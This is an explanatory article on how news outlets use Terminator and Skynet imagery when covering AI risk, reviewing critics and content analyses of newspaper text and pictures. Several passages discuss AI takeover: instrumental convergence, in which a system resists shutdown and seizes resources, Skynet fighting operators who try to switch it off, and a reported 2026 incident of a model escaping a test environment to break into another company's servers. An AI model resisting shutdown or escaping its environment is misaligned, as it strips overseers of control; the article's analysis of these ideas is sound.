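# News Media's Use of Terminator Imagery in Coverage of AI Risk

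## How the Terminator appears in AI news, and why researchers object

Terminator imagery means pictures from the *Terminator* films or modelled on them, and verbal references to the films, the Terminator or Skynet, in news about artificial intelligence (AI). It appears in stories about AI catastrophe (harm on the scale of human extinction or a lasting loss of human control), but also in stories about chatbots, weapons and laboratory research. Researchers have objected to it since at least 2018, for reasons that partly conflict.

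The villain of James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is Skynet, a military computer network that becomes self-aware, comes to see humanity as a threat and starts a nuclear war. Kellman and Bahr (2026) recount in an Associated Press article, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, that Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and that three billion people die on what the films call Judgment Day. Skynet also sends human-looking cyborgs back in time to kill the people who resist it. The most famous of these, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, has a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes under its skin. The skeleton is easier to illustrate than a computer network, which has no face.

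Media researchers call the angle from which a story presents an issue its frame, which makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. For example, a journalist can frame military AI as a machine uprising or as a question of who is responsible for a wrongly chosen target. To measure how common a frame or picture is, researchers do a content analysis, in which coders or software sort a sample of articles or pictures into set categories and count them. Many of the pictures are stock images, which a library licenses for use in unrelated stories. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reported that people in the AI industry think the technology could wipe out humanity within the decade. Its Shutterstock picture of an AI and a human reaching out to one another could also illustrate an article on customer service.

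### Four ways the films enter a story

The simplest use of Terminator imagery is as illustration. For its tenth issue of 2026, the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover titled "Tödliche Intelligenz" (deadly intelligence) with an AI-generated robot head, half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red point. This description comes from *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), a critical article from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. The article does not name the Terminator, but the skull and red eye are close to the films' design.

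A humanoid robot picture is any picture of a human-shaped machine, typically white and shiny, that stands for AI. Terminator imagery is a much narrower category. In September 2025, for example, LADbible used a Getty stock picture of robots to illustrate a story about a book that warns of extinction. The Terminator reference was in the text, where the writer joked about a human travelling back in time to kill the first robot soldier.

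Journalists also use the film as a label for a scenario. On 5 October 2026 the broadcaster Euronews published *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026), an interview with the AI specialist Reinhard Karger about warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. The full headline includes the question of how realistic the AI apocalypse is. "Terminator" here is short for machines wiping people out, and the German and Polish editions kept the word.

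Other stories mention the film to reject the comparison, some to reassure readers and others to alarm them. A headline saying AI is "not the Terminator" doesn't show which to expect. On 27 June 2023, an AFP story that Inquirer Technology ran as *Will AI really destroy humanity?* called Schwarzenegger's cyborg "a seductive image, particularly for the media" and then cited experts who reject it. One of them, the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn, said that robots are not evil, though programmers could make them do evil things. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* uses the contrast to raise alarm. It opens by claiming that the real risks "in no way resemble" the Terminator, because the film's machine lacks extreme intelligence, the one quality people should worry about. VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* jokingly faults Cameron for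 not foreseeing that Skynet would start out by writing terrible erotica.

In July 2026 the film itself became the subject of coverage, after OpenAI announced that one of its models had left a test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr took up the nickname "Skynet Day" for 22 July and wrote an article largely about cinema. They compare the event with scenes from *Aliens*, *Jurassic Park* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* and collect Cameron's later remarks on AI. To show how far the films' vocabulary has spread, they cite General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke in 2016 of "the Terminator conundrum", the problem of machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. They also tell readers that the films' Skynet "is not at hand", so this article too contrasts the films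 with real AI. The copy on a Los Angeles television station's site, ABC7's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), led with a news photograph about OpenAI instead of a film still, so a study that counted pictures rather than words would miss it.

The most lurid example in circulation has not been traced to its original source. It is a headline in which "evil superhuman AI robots" will "rise up like the Terminator", quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about the coverage of technology. Weiss-Blatt places it in the months around *TIME* magazine's "The End of Humanity" cover of June 2023, but the article gives neither the outlet nor the exact date. The nearest match is a few months older. It is the Jamaica Gleaner's *Robots could drive humanity to extinction* (2023), an item from the agency BANG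 Bizarre dated 2 February, in a section called Stranger Than Fiction. The item covers evidence that Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, gave to British MPs. Its opening sentence says AI could make humanity extinct much as in the 1984 film, but Cohen's quoted words, that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", do not mention the film. The headline and the item may share a source, but there is no evidence to confirm it.

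Individual examples show that news outlets use Terminator imagery, but measuring how often they do requires content analyses, such as a Reuters Institute factsheet on newspaper text and a German count of news pictures. Some of the most prominent coverage of AI catastrophe did not use the films. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes headlines about the statement from *The New York Times* and the BBC, both of which plainly mention extinction and experts or industry leaders. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who had signed the statement, was still surprised by the headlines because he had taken it to mean that the risk was worth taking seriously but was no cause for panic.

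### The complaint about today's systems

Most published criticism starts from a mismatch between the picture and the technology. In 2022 a Google employee claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. In a London School of Economics blog post that July, Chubb and Çetin reported that pictures suggesting a robot uprising accompanied the news across the media, and that the Terminator was the most common. They give no count, so this is their impression, and both have a stake in the matter because they advise Better Images of AI, a project that supplies alternative pictures. The mismatch itself is hard to dispute, since LaMDA produced text and had no body.

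Chubb and Çetin think these images do harm in several ways. Pictures that liken machine intelligence to human intelligence make people expect too much of the machine. A sentient robot appears to act alone, which hides the people who built the system and should answer for it. The futuristic look also draws attention away from the effects AI already has on society and the environment.

Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, points out in Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that nobody would illustrate an article about apples with a photograph of a pear, yet stories about large language models carry pictures of unrelated robots. This is an image-to-text gap, a mismatch between what a picture shows and what its article is about. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, a guide to misconceptions about AI, criticizes "ubiquitous Terminator images"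 and recommends using pictures of humanoid robots only in articles explicitly about them. Its examples include R2-D2 from *Star Wars* on an article about small businesses and a toy robot on one about insurance. AI Myths grants that such pairings are harmless in themselves and often funny, although they mislead.

*Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024) examines the pictures that accompany debate on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The nickname "killer robots" seems to encourage images of red-eyed humanoids, many of them from stock databases. Nadibaidze cites Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wants a ban on such weapons, as objecting that the Terminator makes them look like a future concern when they are already being developed and used. Nadibaidze adds that armed forces mostly plan to have people and machines work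 together, including in logistics and data analysis. This raises difficult questions about how agency and responsibility are divided between a soldier and a system, which images of a robot uprising leave out. Such images also make the outcome look inevitable, even though developers and users make choices throughout. Nadibaidze reports that many outlets now use photographs of drones or of soldiers at screens instead, and that some that still use humanoids add a caption saying killer robots do not look like this.

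HIIG criticises *Der Spiegel*'s framing as well as its cover. The institute argues that the magazine's "killing machine" conflates language models that attackers exploit, drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots. The *Spiegel* writers never use the term autonomous weapon systems, under which states have been negotiating since 2014. They also omit the automated systems that already help decide who gets a loan or which posts stay online. HIIG also objects that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task, does not exist, and that no scientific method can check the odds of catastrophe that the magazine quotes from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (25 per cent) and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 per cent). This objection to the forecasts is separate from the criticism of the cover, so a reader can accept that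 criticism and still think Hinton's figure is about right.

Some of this criticism is also now dated. In 2019, when a new sequel reached cinemas, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* that the films' picture of AI did not fit what researchers knew about how such systems work. He said that super-intelligent systems were very far off, that there might be fundamental obstacles to building them, and that the best systems of the day could not have controlled the body of a mouse. He thought people should worry instead about the abuse of AI, for example in surveillance and war.

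By June 2023, Mannie (2023) was listing Bengio in Global News among the leading researchers who thought AI could wipe out humanity. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* named Bengio and Hinton at the top of the signatories to the Center for AI Safety's statement. In May 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* reported Bengio's warning that hyperintelligent machines with their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years. His estimate of how far off the danger was had clearly changed. He may still have disliked the Terminator films, since someone can think they are a poor guide to how AI works and also think the danger is real.

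### The complaint from people who fear catastrophe

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe tend to dislike the imagery because it makes the danger look silly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that people on every side of the debate were annoyed with journalists for putting the Terminator on every article about it. Yudkowsky added that nobody sensible on that side of the argument thinks processors will spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. The journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar complaint on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021. Piper said that science fiction in which robots come to hate humanity and turn up with guns had damaged work on AI risk, because people who have that in mind naturally find the subject ridiculous.

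These researchers want to replace the Terminator scenario with a different worry, called instrumental convergence. A very capable system will do better at almost any goal if it keeps running and controls more resources. People could get in the way by switching it off or taking the resources back, so a system that plans on this basis could act against them without hating them. Yudkowsky's example, which Weiss-Blatt cites as far-fetched speculation, is an AI whose goal is to make diamonds and which uses the atoms in human bodies to do so.

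*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous skluug, quotes both interviews in order to disagree with them. According to skluug, the objectors have misremembered the film. In the first *Terminator*, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, the operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. Neither account mentions hatred, and Kellman and Bahr's summary, written four years later, also gives self-preservation as the motive. Machines that despise humanity appear in other stories, such as *The Matrix*. In skluug's view, the case for concern needs only two premises, both of which are in the film: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

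In the post, skluug also accuses the objectors of poor tactics and some dishonesty. If people warn that machines might exterminate humanity but deny any likeness to a famous film in which machines try to do so, skluug argues, they will leave an audience confused or suspicious. Piper's view that the comparison drives people away and skluug's view that denying it does are both guesses, and the post offers no data for either.

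On Skynet's motive, though, skluug is right. Terminator resembles the real risk there and in the outline of its plot, in which people hand something important to a capable system, and it comes to treat them as an obstacle, resists when they try to switch it off, and turns on them. skluug concedes that much of the rest is different. Most of the film is about a time-travelling assassin. Skynet is supposed to be a new order of intelligence but never does anything especially clever. The war is also a roughly fair fight, whereas a war against a far superior intelligence would not be, and on this point skluug would call the real risk "worse than Terminator".

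The film also shows only one kind of failure, a single system that becomes dangerous quickly. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend), described others in *What failure looks like*. Dylan Matthews of *Vox* drew on that essay in an article arguing that an AI disaster will be creepier than the Terminator and not much like it. Christiano replied that the second of the essay's two scenarios "really is more like Terminator", because the influence AI systems gain in it includes control of the military.

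The film does mislead about consciousness, a difference that skluug mostly leaves out. In the film, the disaster begins when Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a moment. It requires a system that plans well towards a goal, and it applies whether or not that system is aware of anything. Someone who learned about the danger from the film would wrongly watch for self-awareness as the warning sign.

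The researchers' concern resembles Skynet, a piece of software with no body, but magazine covers show the Terminator's skeleton. skluug's defence therefore better supports saying "AI could be like Skynet" than printing a red-eyed skull above an article on chatbots.

### From the picture to the origin of the concern

Some critics say that concern about AI risk itself grew out of science fiction. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, from April 2023, Weiss-Blatt's checklist for spotting an "AI doomer" includes having watched or read too much sci-fi. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces today's fears partly to the disaster films that followed the atomic bomb, such as *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and *Dr. Strangelove*. Neither argument is based on news images, but those images make the idea easy to believe because they make the worry look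 like science fiction.

A Terminator picture is unlikely to indicate whether researchers have good reasons for their claims, because of how newsrooms choose pictures. Mustaklem says it would be very unusual for a researcher, or even the journalist, to help choose the final photograph. A separate department handles visuals, and the stock libraries it uses mostly offer cyborgs and blue brains. Nadibaidze notes that researchers often have no say even in the pictures on their own books and articles. Newsrooms also want clicks. The BBC's 2019 piece criticised outlets that put Terminator stills on minor research news, then asked its readers whether they would have clicked without the killer robot photo.

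Verbal comparisons can come from the newsroom too, as the BANG Bizarre item on Cohen suggests. A clearer case, unrelated to catastrophe, appears in dot.LA's *The AI Killer Robots Are Here, According to Lazy Journalists*, from June 2023. It describes a Fox News report on self-healing synthetic skin from Stanford University, which opened with the prospect of robots in human-like skin "similar to the cyborg assassin" of the films. The comparison is not evidence that the Stanford team got its research programme from the films, just as the toy robot in AI Myths' example is not evidence that insurance software descends from it. A Terminator reference in a story about extinction is no better evidence that the concern came from the films.

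A more serious version of the argument is that films shaped the researchers directly, whatever editors do. Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that everyone has grown up watching AI take over the world on screen and that "we have all been primed". That may well be true, but "all" includes the researchers who think the danger is nonsense, so it cannot explain why some worry and others do not. In a longer account in Freethink, Weiss-Blatt traces the worry to the LessWrong forum, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the effective altruism movement and money from a few very rich donors. That history is hostile and open to dispute, but it concerns arguments, institutions and funding rather than films. Even if a researcher first met the idea in a cinema, the only way to tell whether they argue for it well is to examine the argument.

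The films are equally poor evidence for the concern. skluug closes by suggesting that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen, and Kellman and Bahr write that Skynet now looks "more like a forecast". But they also repeat the legend that Cameron got the idea from a fever dream while sick from food.

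## What studies of newspaper text found

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, thinks research shows that industry sources lead coverage of AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Nielsen also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, which found that coverage was mostly positive and treated AI as an economic subject. These findings are close to the opposite of what many people who build AI complain about, which is that the news is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen recalls hearing this complaint privately from computer scientists, and grants that some articles do carry a still from a *Terminator* film.

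Both sides could be right, since a newspaper might print product news on most days and still mention the Terminator nearly every time it wrote about AI's dangers. Testing this would require counting Terminator references, but researchers have mostly counted broader categories, such as science fiction, threats or talk of killer robots.

### Killer robots

Part of Nielsen's case comes from a factsheet he co-wrote, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed 760 articles about AI that six mainstream British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Industry products, announcements or initiatives prompted nearly 60 per cent of the news articles. The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) gives examples ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation.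 Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did.

Stories prompted by commercial or scientific news can still mention the Terminator. The Fox News report on synthetic skin, for example, covered a laboratory result but opened with the film's cyborg. Industry sources are sometimes pessimistic too. Elon Musk's fears of AI taking over came up in 88 of the British articles, about 12 per cent of the sample. More than half of the 88 were in MailOnline. Of the six outlets, only MailOnline would have given its readers in 2018 good reason to think the press was obsessed with an AI takeover.

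Brennen and colleagues also examined the complaint about killer robots. Some of the coverage they quote does mention the Terminator, but most killer-robot coverage dealt with real events, and only a minority was sensational. This is plausible, since by then states had been negotiating over autonomous weapons for four years, and an article with "killer robots" in its headline could be ordinary diplomatic news.

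They also doubted the charge that such stories distract people from the harms AI already does. The charge assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention for AI, so that time spent reading about killer robots is time not spent reading about biased software. If a lurid headline instead draws in people who would otherwise have read nothing about AI, coverage of the other problems loses no readers and might even gain some. The factsheet doesn't settle which of these happens. It also didn't count references to the Terminator or code any pictures, so it doesn't show how many of the 760 articles used the film.

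In a much larger study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published up to 2020 by 325 US news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for four frames: AI as a competition, an economic gold rush, the end of work, and killer robots. The killer-robots frame appeared 480 times, or in roughly 0.4 per cent of the AI articles. Its share peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active, and had fallen to 0.2 per cent in 2020. The researchers write that the *Terminator* franchise has shaped the popular imagination, but that the press has increasingly adopted other frames.

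These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the press is not obsessed with killer robots, because they depend on the search terms and on what counts as news. The search terms include "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", but also "laws of war" and the number of a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. An article on treaty law could therefore count, while one that compared a chatbot to the Terminator might not. The source with the most articles using any of the four frames was PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, and many of the articles with no frame were plain financial reporting. In *The New York Times*, by contrast, the killer-robots frame was the most common of the four, with 121 uses against 105 for competition and 7 for the gold rush.

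### Science fiction as a subject

Another approach is to classify each article by its main topic. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, collected 2,485 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from five US newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. Three graduate students coded the sample for topic and frame, after a trial on 40 articles in which their agreement averaged 0.8 (1 would be perfect). Most of the collection came from *The New York Times*. Only 14 articles came from the one tabloid, the *New York Post*, so the sample provides very little evidence about tabloids, where one would expect Terminator imagery to be most common.

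Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 articles, and science and technology of 96. The categories closest to Terminator imagery in the paper's table of topics were threats, the main topic of 34 articles (8.5 per cent), and science fiction, the main topic of 15 (3.8 per cent). Neither figure shows how often the imagery appeared, because an article about a new film would go under science fiction, and a business story with one joke about Skynet would stay under business.

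How newspapers described the dangers may matter more than how often they did. The coders used a three-point scale to rate how specifically each article discussed risks and benefits. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Threats to human existence scored relatively low, as did the idea of AI as a runaway train. Journalists tended to explain how AI might take someone's job but were vaguer about how it might end the human race. A film title can replace the missing explanation because readers already know the plot, though the coding can't show whether journalists used it that way.

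Chuan and colleagues also separated articles about a single event from those about a broader theme. Event stories made up 61 per cent of the sample, but articles on threats were more likely to be thematic. That might be one reason the subject attracts stock pictures, since a general discussion of danger has no event to photograph.

The 15 science-fiction articles are too few to show whether science fiction makes coverage darker. Seven of them mentioned risks and no benefits, when about three would be expected if topic and risk were unrelated. This difference is barely statistically significant by the usual threshold. It would not be significant if the coders had sorted one of those seven articles differently, which could easily have happened with agreement of 0.8.

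German researchers Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) drew a firmer conclusion, at least in the title of their study, *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*. They examined 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 that had AI in the headline or opening paragraph. They used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. People then read examples and name the groups. Of the 25 topics, "AI in Fiction" made up 4.2 per cent of the coverage, and "Future AI", which covers dystopias, utopias and superintelligence, made up 2.7 per cent. Only 85 articles were more than half about AI in fiction, and only 27 were more than half about the distant future.

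"Hardly any" is still a little strong, because AI in fiction ranked tenth of the 25 topics, ahead of both ethics and medicine. Its distinguishing words include the German for "film" and "novel", and *Tatort*, a long-running television crime series, so the topic seems to consist largely of reviews and other arts coverage rather than articles that use a film to explain a technology. A passing mention of the Terminator in an article on factory robots would have been counted only as part of the "Robotics" topic. Kieslich and colleagues show that German newspapers seldom wrote about AI as fiction or prophecy, but not how often they borrowed from fiction when writing about something else.

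*From Skynet to Siri*, a small study written as a University of Delaware thesis in 2018, found that most stories were positive but that "runaway science" was one of the two most common frames.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the *Daily Mail*, *The Sun* and the *New York Post*, which earlier studies had mostly neglected. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They found the articles through Google's search engine, which may favour recent pages. This may explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it.

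Linguists use "frame" more narrowly than media researchers do, to mean the kind of situation a word calls up. The verb "warn", for instance, calls up a warning, with a speaker and a topic. Software labelled these frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings tripled as a share of all frames.

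Two of the researchers then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. The rest were neutral or described AI helping against some other danger. Much of the rise came from concrete worries such as fraud and cheating in exams, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Chuan and colleagues had found similar vagueness in older coverage of threats to human existence.

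Talk of catastrophe did not clearly take up a larger share of AI coverage. The frame for catastrophes grew about as fast as everything else, though it is a crude measure because it would also count a sentence about AI that forecasts floods. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9 per cent of AI articles, but their number rose from 15 to 100. Someone who skimmed the general news would therefore have met the subject more than six times as often, which may be why so many people remember 2023 as the year when AI doom was everywhere. The increase also lends some support to the doubt about a fixed supply of attention, at least as far as the number of articles goes.

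The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. It therefore misses nearly all the coverage of the statement, and the *TIME* cover that followed.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The articles stop on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before ChatGPT appeared, so they are useful as a baseline but can't show how coverage changed afterwards. Human coders assigned 35.5 per cent of the frames they found to progress, meaning AI's practical uses and concrete harms. They put visions of both apocalypse and paradise in a "boon and bane" frame, so the overall size of that frame doesn't measure fear.

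Zai and colleagues also analysed the same articles with software, which gave different results for tone. Within the progress frame, the human coders found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The researchers attributed the difference to the software's poor handling of context. Claims that AI news is overwhelmingly positive or negative are therefore somewhat doubtful if they rest on software analysis alone.

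Two studies of quality newspapers found journalists more critical than Nielsen's account would suggest. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. Their coverage showed fascination with ChatGPT but was also more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a cautious tone in three leading US dailies, which became more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools. Critical coverage is not necessarily apocalyptic, and the US dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures, which leaves relatively little room for references to Skynet.

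### The trouble with counting over all AI articles

Most of these percentages are shares of all articles about AI, including many phone reviews, earnings reports and announcements of university funding, where Terminator imagery is unlikely. The critics object to how journalists write about AI's dangers. Testing that complaint requires the share of articles on AI risk, and especially on AI catastrophe, that use the imagery.

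The share of articles that mention existential risk depends on which articles are counted. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify articles that described any effect of AI, then to list the harms in each and sort them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 7.24 per cent mentioned an existential risk, such as the end of the human race or loss of control over AI. Those roughly 1,180 articles made up 2.8 per cent of the full collection.

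Suppose, for illustration, that a third of those 1,180 articles mentioned the Terminator and no other article did. People reading about AI catastrophe would often come across the film, but it would appear in fewer than one in a hundred of all AI articles.

| Base | Articles | Share on existential risk | Share mentioning the Terminator, if a third of those do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles | 42,853 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
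| Articles describing any effect of AI | 32,439 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Articles describing a harm | 16,312 | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Articles on existential risk | about 1,180 | 100% | 33% |

The true figure could be far above or below a third. Catastrophe stories make up only 2.8 per cent of the collection, so the film could appear in every one of them and still have a low share of all AI news. That low share therefore does little to answer the critics' question.

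The 7.24 per cent figure is approximate. On a human-labelled test set, GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the harms into a clearly wrong category, and the researchers kept only the categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often, in 9.1 per cent of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets.

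Journalists used the killer-robots frame more than usual in 2020, even though its share of AI news had fallen to 0.2 per cent. Imbrie and colleagues recorded 96 uses that year, compared with an average of about 53 a year over the nine years they tracked. The share fell because other AI news had grown much faster.

In a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out that studies of AI news rarely focus on risks. Their own comparison of risk coverage in six countries suggests that even coverage of harm is mostly about things other than extinction. Left-leaning US outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental damage, and right-leaning ones about malicious people misusing AI. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova chose British articles on existential risk and examined their links to science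 fiction. Those articles are the right place to start, but a close reading of a selection can only show how the links work, not how common they are.

It would not be hard to produce the missing count by searching for "Terminator" and "Skynet" in the roughly 1,180 articles that GPT-4o flagged. A person would still have to read the results, because a keyword search can't separate journalists who use the comparison from those who reject it, as an AFP journalist did in 2023. The collection would also need updating, since it ends well before the "Skynet Day" stories of July 2026. A text search would also miss articles that show the Terminator only in a picture.

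## What studies of news pictures found

Few researchers have counted the pictures on AI news, and their results seem to conflict. The most detailed count, published in 2025 by a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, found that robots were a small and shrinking minority of the pictures in German newspapers' AI coverage. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to sort pictures from an AI news site and found that robots were the most common type. Much of the conflict arises because the teams counted different things and calculated shares of different totals.

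### People and robots in the German press

The Karlsruhe team studied the print editions of six national quality newspapers and magazines, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and *Der Spiegel*. They searched for articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle, published either in 2019 or in the twelve months from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 589 illustrated articles they found contained 818 pictures, 150 from 2019 and 668 from the later period.

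Three coders then listed the main objects in each picture, such as a person, a robot or a computer, following the rules in the *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024). A scientist standing next to a robot counted as one person and one robot. Objects of the same kind counted once, so a row of ten robots counted as one robot.

People made up 44 per cent of the objects in the pictures in 2019 and 45 per cent in 2022/23. Most appeared because the article was about them, and the most common professions were scientists, managers and artists. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent. The team suggests that journalists began to picture AI as an ordinary program instead of a walking machine after using ChatGPT themselves. This is a guess about what journalists were thinking, but it fits the 2022/23 pictures, in which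 ChatGPT and computer chips were the most common computer objects.

The team classed 97 per cent of the later robots as human-like, up from 80 per cent in 2019. Their category includes robotic arms, prostheses and machines that work in direct contact with people, so some of these robots may not have had a full human form.

### How the denominator changes the answer

The 7 per cent figure is a share of all the objects in the pictures, and most of those objects had nothing to do with how an editor imagines AI. In 2022/23, the coders recorded 67 robots among 1,009 objects. Because they could record a robot only once per picture, about 67 of the 668 pictures, or 10 per cent, showed robots. If each of those pictures belonged to a different article, 14 per cent of the illustrated articles showed a robot.

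Critics of robot pictures mostly care about which pictures editors choose to show AI itself. The coders separately recorded what each picture depicted, with one answer per picture. AI was the answer for 37 per cent of the pictures in 2019 (about 55) and 23 per cent in 2022/23 (about 154). If all the robots were in these pictures, they appeared in about 63 per cent of them in 2019 and 44 per cent in 2022/23. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because a photograph of an inventor beside a robot could count as a picture of a person.

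| Share of | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| All objects in the pictures | 16% | 7% |
| All pictures | 23% | 10% |
| Articles with a picture | at most 28% | at most 14% |
| Pictures meant to show AI itself | at most 63% | at most 44% |

The claims "Robots are rare in AI news" and "nearly half of all pictures of AI are robots" could therefore both describe the same newspapers in the same year. All four rows also leave out articles without a picture, which were a little under half of the articles the team found for 2019.

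The share of robots fell whichever total it was measured against, but their number rose from about 35 in 2019 to 67 in the year after ChatGPT's release, because the six publications printed more than four times as many pictures.

### Did the robots match the articles?

The Karlsruhe team also looked for mismatches between pictures and articles, such as a robot above a story on chatbots, and found no marked mismatch. They reported that robots illustrated only 8 per cent of articles about generative AI, which produces text or pictures, and concluded that most robot pictures accompanied stories about robotics.

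Their own figures don't support that conclusion very well. They paired each object with the kinds of AI that its article discussed, and the percentages for 2022/23 work out at 72 pairings that involve a robot. Of these, 37 were with generative AI, 20 with AI in general, and only 3 with reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error that the team considers the natural subject for robot pictures. Articles that discussed several kinds of AI are counted more than once, but this is unlikely to change the result much.

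German articles on ChatGPT seldom had a picture of a robot, but around half of the robots pictured were in articles on generative AI, which usually has no body. Mustaklem's complaint to the Reuters Institute is fair for many of these robot pictures. It is less fair as a description of the German quality press, where it applies to perhaps a few dozen pictures a year. Some older pictures were also odd matches for their subjects. In 2019, the only two objects paired with financial AI were robots.

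### Why other studies found more robots

Yeqing Kong's 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence in news photographs* compared American and Chinese newspapers. People appeared in 72 per cent of the pictures in *The New York Times* and 85 per cent of those in *China Daily*. The German figures of 44 and 45 per cent are not directly comparable, because they are shares of objects rather than pictures. Recalculated as shares of pictures, they become roughly 64 per cent for 2019 and 68 per cent for 2022/23, close to the figure for *The New York Times*. Kong also found that photographs showing AI typically showed a humanoid robot.

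The findings of Zhai and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the rest. They took their pictures from AITopics, a site run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that gathers AI stories from across the web. An image-recognition network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a second program put pictures with similar numbers into ten groups. The researchers then looked at the groups and described three broad visual frames. One brings AI closer to daily life, one shows humans and machines as friends or rivals, and one is sensational, with strong reds and blues or famous faces. Pictures of robots were the most common type, and they became more common between 2015 and 2019.

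The most common of the ten groups might hold only a little over a tenth of the pictures. Software that groups pictures by appearance could also easily split people across several groups while keeping shiny white robots together, so robots could rank first even if more pictures showed people. As the Karlsruhe team points out, Zhai and colleagues don't list all the outlets they used or explain the automated sorting in detail, so it is difficult to judge how far the result applies to newspapers.

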